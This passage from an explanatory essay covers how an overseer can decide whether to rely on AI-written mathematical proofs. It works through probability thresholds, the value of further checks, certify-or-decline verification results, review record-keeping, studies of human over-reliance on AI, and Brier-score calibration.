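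Christiano and colleagues point out that a logical inductor wouldn't automatically raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture when someone presented the heuristic argument for it. It would do so only if such arguments had predicted well in the past. A heuristic estimate, by contrast, can change as soon as someone notices new structure, but it comes with no evidence of how often such estimates are right.

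Heuristic methods can also estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling. Telling a failure rate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ random tests, but reasoning about a circuit's structure can sometimes distinguish them quickly.

Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They caution that they can't tell how often someone could make an equally convincing argument for a false conclusion. An overseer could treat claims supported this way as another class of lemmas and record how many turn out to be true. If nine in ten do, the next one deserves a probability of about 0.9, even if its heuristic argument gives 0.9999.

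## Deciding, recording and scoring

An overseer who is 75% sure that the 40-step proof is sound still has to decide whether to rely on it. That depends on how much they would gain if the proof is sound and how much they would lose if it isn't.

Call the gain V and the loss L, and suppose that declining to rely on the proof brings neither. If the proof is sound with probability p, relying on it is worth pV − (1 − p)L on average. This is zero or more when

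p ≥ L / (V + L)

Bańka and Chudziak derive the same threshold for deciding whether to release an AI-written document. If the gain V is 1 and the loss L is 9, the threshold is 90%. At a posterior of 75%, relying on the proof would lose 1.5 on average, so the overseer should decline or keep checking until the posterior reaches 90%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to V. It is 50% when they are equal and 99% when L is 99 times V.

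The overseer needs the probability of the specific claim they are relying on. If the formula would have a 60% chance of being true even with an unsound proof, then 75% confidence that the proof is sound gives 90% confidence in the formula, which just reaches the threshold for someone who only needs the formula to be true. A journal editor deciding whether to publish the proof should use the 75%.

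If declining also causes a loss, D, the threshold falls to (L − D)/(V + L), so a delay that causes a loss of 0.5 lowers it from 90% to 85%.

### When another check is worth its cost

Suppose the overseer could commission a review that passes every sound proof and one in five unsound ones. The table shows what the review is worth when V is 1 and L is 9, assuming the overseer declines any proof that fails the review.

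| Probability that the proof is sound | Best decision without the review | Average value without it | Average value with it | Most the review is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | Decline | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 90% | Either | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 95% | Rely | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| 99% | Rely | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

With a starting confidence of 50%, a pass would raise confidence only to 83%, so the overseer would decline whatever the review found. The review would be worth doing only if they planned further checks. It is most useful when confidence is at the threshold, where the overseer is least sure what to do.

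Two checks can be worth running together even if neither is worth running alone. Suppose an overseer is 75% confident that a proof is sound, and a cheaper check passes half of unsound proofs. One pass raises the overseer's confidence to 86%, which isn't enough to accept the proof, but two independent passes raise it to 92%. The pair is worth 0.19 before costs. The overseer runs the second check only if the proof passes the first, which averages 1.875 checks per proof, so the plan is worthwhile if each check costs less than 0.10.

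False alarms reduce the value of a review. If the original review also objected to 10% of sound proofs, an overseer who was 99% confident beforehand would still be 92.5% confident after an objection. That is above the threshold, so an objection alone shouldn't change the decision. The overseer should look at the disputed step, which will usually be far more informative.

### Relying on a claim in ways that can be undone

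An overseer could also rely on the formula in a limited way, using it to decide which problem to work on next without publishing anything that depends on it. This might gain 0.3 if the proof is sound and lose 0.5 in wasted work if it isn't. The threshold for this limited use would then be a 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, probability that the proof is sound. At 75% it is worthwhile, with an average gain of 0.10.

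The overseer should decline below 62.5%, use the formula only in reversible ways between 62.5% and about 92%, and rely on it fully above that. The upper threshold is slightly higher than the original 90% because full reliance is now compared with limited use, which is worth more than nothing.

The overseer can undo reliance on a claim only if they can find everything that used it. A formula copied into a colleague's program without a note of its status may be very hard to withdraw.

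### What a certify-or-decline system costs

Some AI systems decide for themselves whether to certify an answer or decline to give one. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested one called Theoria. One language model solves the problem, another rewrites the answer as separate steps, and others judge each step. The system can repair a rejected step a limited number of times before it certifies the answer or declines.

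The tests used graduate-level science questions (GPQA), problems from a 2025 high-school mathematics competition (AIME) and easier mathematics problems (MATH-500). These are the results for the strongest configuration:

| Test | Correct without verification | Share of attempts certified | Correct among certified answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3% | 35.0% | 87.6% |
| AIME | 48.9% | 21.1% | 94.7% |
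| MATH-500 | 96.7% | 86.7% | 98.5% |

The AIME result is based on only 19 certified answers. All the models were publicly downloadable, and they are well behind the best systems of late 2026.

Verification took about 44,800 tokens of output per GPQA problem, against 5,300 for a single answer. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write.) Counting the text the models read as well, it took about 19 times as many tokens as a single answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared it with a simpler method using the same amount of output: generating eight answers and accepting one only if enough of them agreed. This also answered 35% of the questions, and 82.9% of its answers were correct. The difference of 4.8 percentage points between the methods has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so it's unclear which is better. Voting among 30 answers took about 1.6 times the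 verifier's total tokens. It answered 41% of the questions, and 92.7% of those answers were correct.

The study doesn't include values for right and wrong answers, but an overseer's threshold implies their ratio. At a 90% threshold, the loss from a wrong answer (L) is nine times the gain from a right one (V). In 300 GPQA attempts, the system certified 92 correct answers and 13 wrong ones. With V at 1 and L at 9, relying on all of them gives 92 − 117, a net loss of 25. The system certified 51 of these answers only after adding a premise, such as a choice of units, and 11 of those were wrong. Of the 54 it certified without an added premise, 52 were correct, which gives 52 − 18, a net gain of 34. An overseer with a 90% threshold should therefore accept only the answers certified without an added premise, though 54 is a small sample.

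When the solver is already good, relying only on certified answers can be worse than relying on every answer. On MATH-500, with L at 9, relying only on certified answers is worth 0.74 per attempt and relying on every answer is worth 0.67. With L at 1, relying only on certified answers is worth less, 0.84 compared with 0.93, because the system leaves many correct answers uncertified. Neither comparison includes the cost of the extra tokens.

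A refusal to certify was weak evidence that an answer was wrong. In a diagnostic run with a different configuration, 88 problems ran to completion. For 52 of them, no judge saw an argument because the system had failed to rewrite the answer in the required form.

Certified answers can also come with bad arguments. Gupta and colleagues gave the 105 certified GPQA arguments to outside AI models, which did not see the correct answers. The models accepted 61% to 68% of the arguments, depending on how the researchers combined the models' verdicts, although 87.6% of the answers were right. No person checked these verdicts, so some rejections may be mistaken. An overseer who needs a sound argument still shouldn't treat the 87.6% as the chance of having one.

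### What a useful record contains

Someone may later need to know what the overseer's decision was based on. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) shows how much a verdict alone can leave out. It examines 18 reviews of the ten results that OpenAI announced on August 1, 2026, with at least one review for each result. The audit found no confirmed error in a main result that had survived scrutiny, but the reviews differed greatly in depth. For example, one reviewer of Chapter 1 recalculated a central constant but did not rederive all the estimates behind it.

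Sienicki and Sienicki sort review outcomes into four statuses. The last column of the table adds a way an overseer could use each status.

| Status | Meaning | Effect on confidence in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed error | A reviewer has established a false statement, an invalid inference, a violated condition or a counterexample | The proof fails as written, and the overseer has to estimate the chance of a repair |
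| Unresolved gap | A necessary step lacks enough justification for others to verify it | Falls, by an amount that depends on how likely someone is to fill the gap |
| Expository omission | A derivation is missing or too brief, but a reader can recover it without changing the claim | Little change once somebody has written it out |
| Verification incomplete | The reviewer did not check deeply enough to judge the step either way | No change from that step |

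Without the last status, reviewers tend to record an unread step as a pass. Chapter 8, which proves an upper limit on the volume of certain convex shapes, shows why the status is needed. One reviewer asked for minor revisions. Another asked for major revisions because several analytic passages were too compressed to verify, but offered no counterexample. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as incompletely verified and warn against averaging the two recommendations. OpenAI also released Lean proofs of all ten main results. If the Lean statement for Chapter 8 matches the theorem, only the written argument remains in doubt.

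In an early review, the reviewers wrongly objected to a condition in Chapter 6, which is about quantum games played many times in parallel. The condition involves the average probability of losing, and the manuscript marks losing with a bar over the symbol for winning. The bar disappeared when software extracted the text from the PDF, so the reviewers read a condition about winning, which really was faulty. They withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page, and the public record keeps both the objection and the reason for withdrawing it.

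An overseer should therefore record exactly which file the reviewer read. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend a standard header that gives the version of the manuscript with a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does), the date, the reviewer's expertise, what the review covered, any AI tools used, the version of any Lean code, and the results the reviewer accepted without checking. The overseer should be equally exact about what later evidence supports. For example, a paper by Song proves a stronger version of the main result in Chapter 7. This supports OpenAI's conclusion if the two papers use the same definitions, but it isn't a check of OpenAI's proof.

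For the 40-step proof, an overseer could write:

> I read version 2 from the typeset PDF on December 3. I examined steps 4, 12, 17, 23 and 31 in full, which I judged the riskiest, and found no errors. I took the theorem cited in step 23 on trust and did not read the other 35 steps. I put the probability that the proof has no fatal error at 75% and the probability that the formula is true at 90%. I am using the formula only for planning.

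Sienicki and Sienicki organized the review project and contributed to its Chapter 6 review, so in their audit they are partly assessing their own work. The 18 documents don't come from 18 independent reviewers, and three of the ten chapters have only one review each. Reviewers call some results "highly likely" to be correct, but nobody has tested how often such judgments are right. The audit is therefore more useful as a model for keeping records than as a measure of how reliable OpenAI's proofs are.

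### Advice on AI-written proofs

The website for the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, dealt with AI-written proofs earlier than most. In February 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao drew attention to the site's guidance on increasing confidence in such proofs, and wrote that much of it applies to other problems. He particularly recommended formalizing a proof in Lean. But he warned that a certificate an AI produces without an expert's supervision can be worthless, because of extra axioms, malicious code or an error in the formal statement.

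The site also needs people willing to judge the proofs. After the release of GPT-5.5, Tao reported that nearly twenty claimed solutions were awaiting assessment, up from one or two at a time. According to Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), many of the AI-written proofs submitted there are probably correct, but no expert has vouched for a substantial number of them. Some people said they weren't qualified to check the proofs they submitted. A record should therefore name the person who vouches for a proof, or note that nobody does.

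Tao adds that AI-written proofs can be too polished. Human authors often leave signs that they found a step difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to decide where to slow down. An AI-written proof may present its hardest step as smoothly as its easiest, in which case an overseer has to identify risky steps from the mathematics rather than from awkward writing.

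Tao has also proposed that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. This is stricter than the threshold p ≥ L/(V + L), because a result can be almost certainly true and still fail Tao's rule. The rule makes sense for a journal whose readers want to understand a proof, but less sense for an engineer who only needs the formula.

### How people respond to partial verification

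An overseer's confidence may not follow the evidence in the record. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 23 university students, most of them undergraduates, used a system that checks linear algebra proofs. The students wrote ordinary mathematics, and the system translated each step into Lean, checked it, and translated the Lean back so the student could compare it with what they meant. The students rated their confidence in their proofs from 1 to 5.

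When the system marked a whole proof as verified and the student had doubted it, the student's confidence rose only as they went through the steps and confirmed that each translation matched what they meant. One student, who had given a rating of 2, was surprised to see the proof marked correct and became more confident only after making this comparison.

The students were right to compare the steps, because the system mistranslated about 2% of correct steps and 19% of incorrect ones, often by repairing a small mistake to get the Lean code to compile. A check mark could then appear beside a step that was wrong as the student had written it. Students recognized most mistranslations, agreeing with experts on 83% of them. In the three cases where they missed one, they made no useful progress on their next attempt, usually because the green check mark had drawn their attention elsewhere.

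This is modest evidence about overseers. Guo and colleagues had no comparison group, and the students were judging their own proofs, which they understood better than an overseer understands an AI's. The researchers also asked the students after each check whether the translations were accurate, and the students might not have compared the steps without that question.

Other experiments in which people judged AI answers have found both too much reliance and too little. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but the chatbot's answer came first and shaped how they checked it. Some participants who trusted the chatbot accepted its answers without checking, or asked it for confirmation. A warmer conversational style made people more likely to agree with the chatbot when they were unsure.

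*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two aids with giving people the source document. The first, an explanation written by a language model, made people accept the AI's answers more often and trust the AI more, even though they didn't trust the explanation any more than the other material. The second, TopK, made them accept fewer answers. The researchers suggest that people may have preferred to reject an answer when they couldn't fully validate it. With V at 1 and L at 9, it would be a mistake to reject any answer more than 90% likely to be right for that reason.

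These experiments are hard to combine into one estimate of how much people over-rely on AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of the field, lists some studies that asked people how much they relied on an AI and others that observed whether they took its answer instead of looking one up.

Good checking may not require distrust, either. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that people may check a chatbot's answers routinely, whatever they think of it, and notes that earlier studies had not directly tested whether trust reduces checking in everyday use. An overseer could make checking routine by fixing the number of checks in advance. To limit the influence of labels and explanations, they could also write down a probability before seeing the claimant's explanation or another checker's verdict, and a second one afterwards.

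### Scoring past judgments

An overseer has to learn which claims were true to find out whether their probabilities were accurate. Unlike a logical inductor, a person isn't guaranteed to become calibrated eventually. The overseer can write down a probability for each claim, later choose some claims at random, and have someone check those in full. The checker shouldn't know the original probability, since it could influence the verdict.

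The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability of each claim and its outcome, counted as 1 if the claim proved sound and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. An overseer gets the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

Suppose an overseer has followed up 20 randomly chosen proofs.

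| Stated probability | Proofs | Found sound | Share sound | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 1.200 |
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.800 |
| 95% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 1.825 |
| All | 20 | 15 | 75% | 3.825 |

The Brier score is 3.825/20, or 0.191. Almost half of the total comes from the two unsound proofs that the overseer had rated at 95%, which contribute 0.9025 each. Someone who rated every proof at 75%, without being able to tell them apart, would have scored slightly better, at 0.188. If every 95% rating had been 80% instead, the overseer would have scored 0.180.

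The table suggests but doesn't prove that the overseer is too confident at 95%. A calibrated overseer would have at least two failures in ten such judgments about 9% of the time. The difference would be much clearer after 50 judgments at 95%, because a calibrated overseer would have two or three failures on average, while one who was right only 80% of the time would have ten.

Overconfidence at 95% also matters more than the score shows. With a 90% threshold, the overseer would have relied on all ten of those proofs, gaining 8 and losing 18.

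### Following up only the doubtful claims

Fully checking only the claims that seemed doubtful can hide poor calibration on the others. In the table, the overseer would check only the five proofs rated at 60%. Three of the five were sound, so the overseer would appear perfectly calibrated and never discover the problem at 95%.

Following up only the claims that somebody later questioned causes a different bias. Suppose a well-calibrated overseer gave each of 100 proofs an 80% chance of being sound, and 80 of them are. Readers later question 16 of the 20 unsound proofs and 14 of the 80 sound ones. If the overseer checks only those 30, they will find that 14, or 47%, are sound and wrongly conclude that their 80% estimate was far too high. Checking only successes biases the result the other way, as with AI companies' announced solutions, which Epoch AI calls "a numerator without a denominator".

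The overseer can still check every doubtful claim, as long as they also check a random sample of the others and weight it to represent all of them. In the example, nobody questioned 70 of the 100 proofs. Suppose the overseer checks 14 of those 70, chosen at random, and finds 13 sound. Each sampled proof represents five, so about 65 of the 70 are probably sound. Adding the 14 sound proofs found among the 30 doubtful ones gives an estimate of 79, close to the true figure of 80, after 44 full checks instead of 100.
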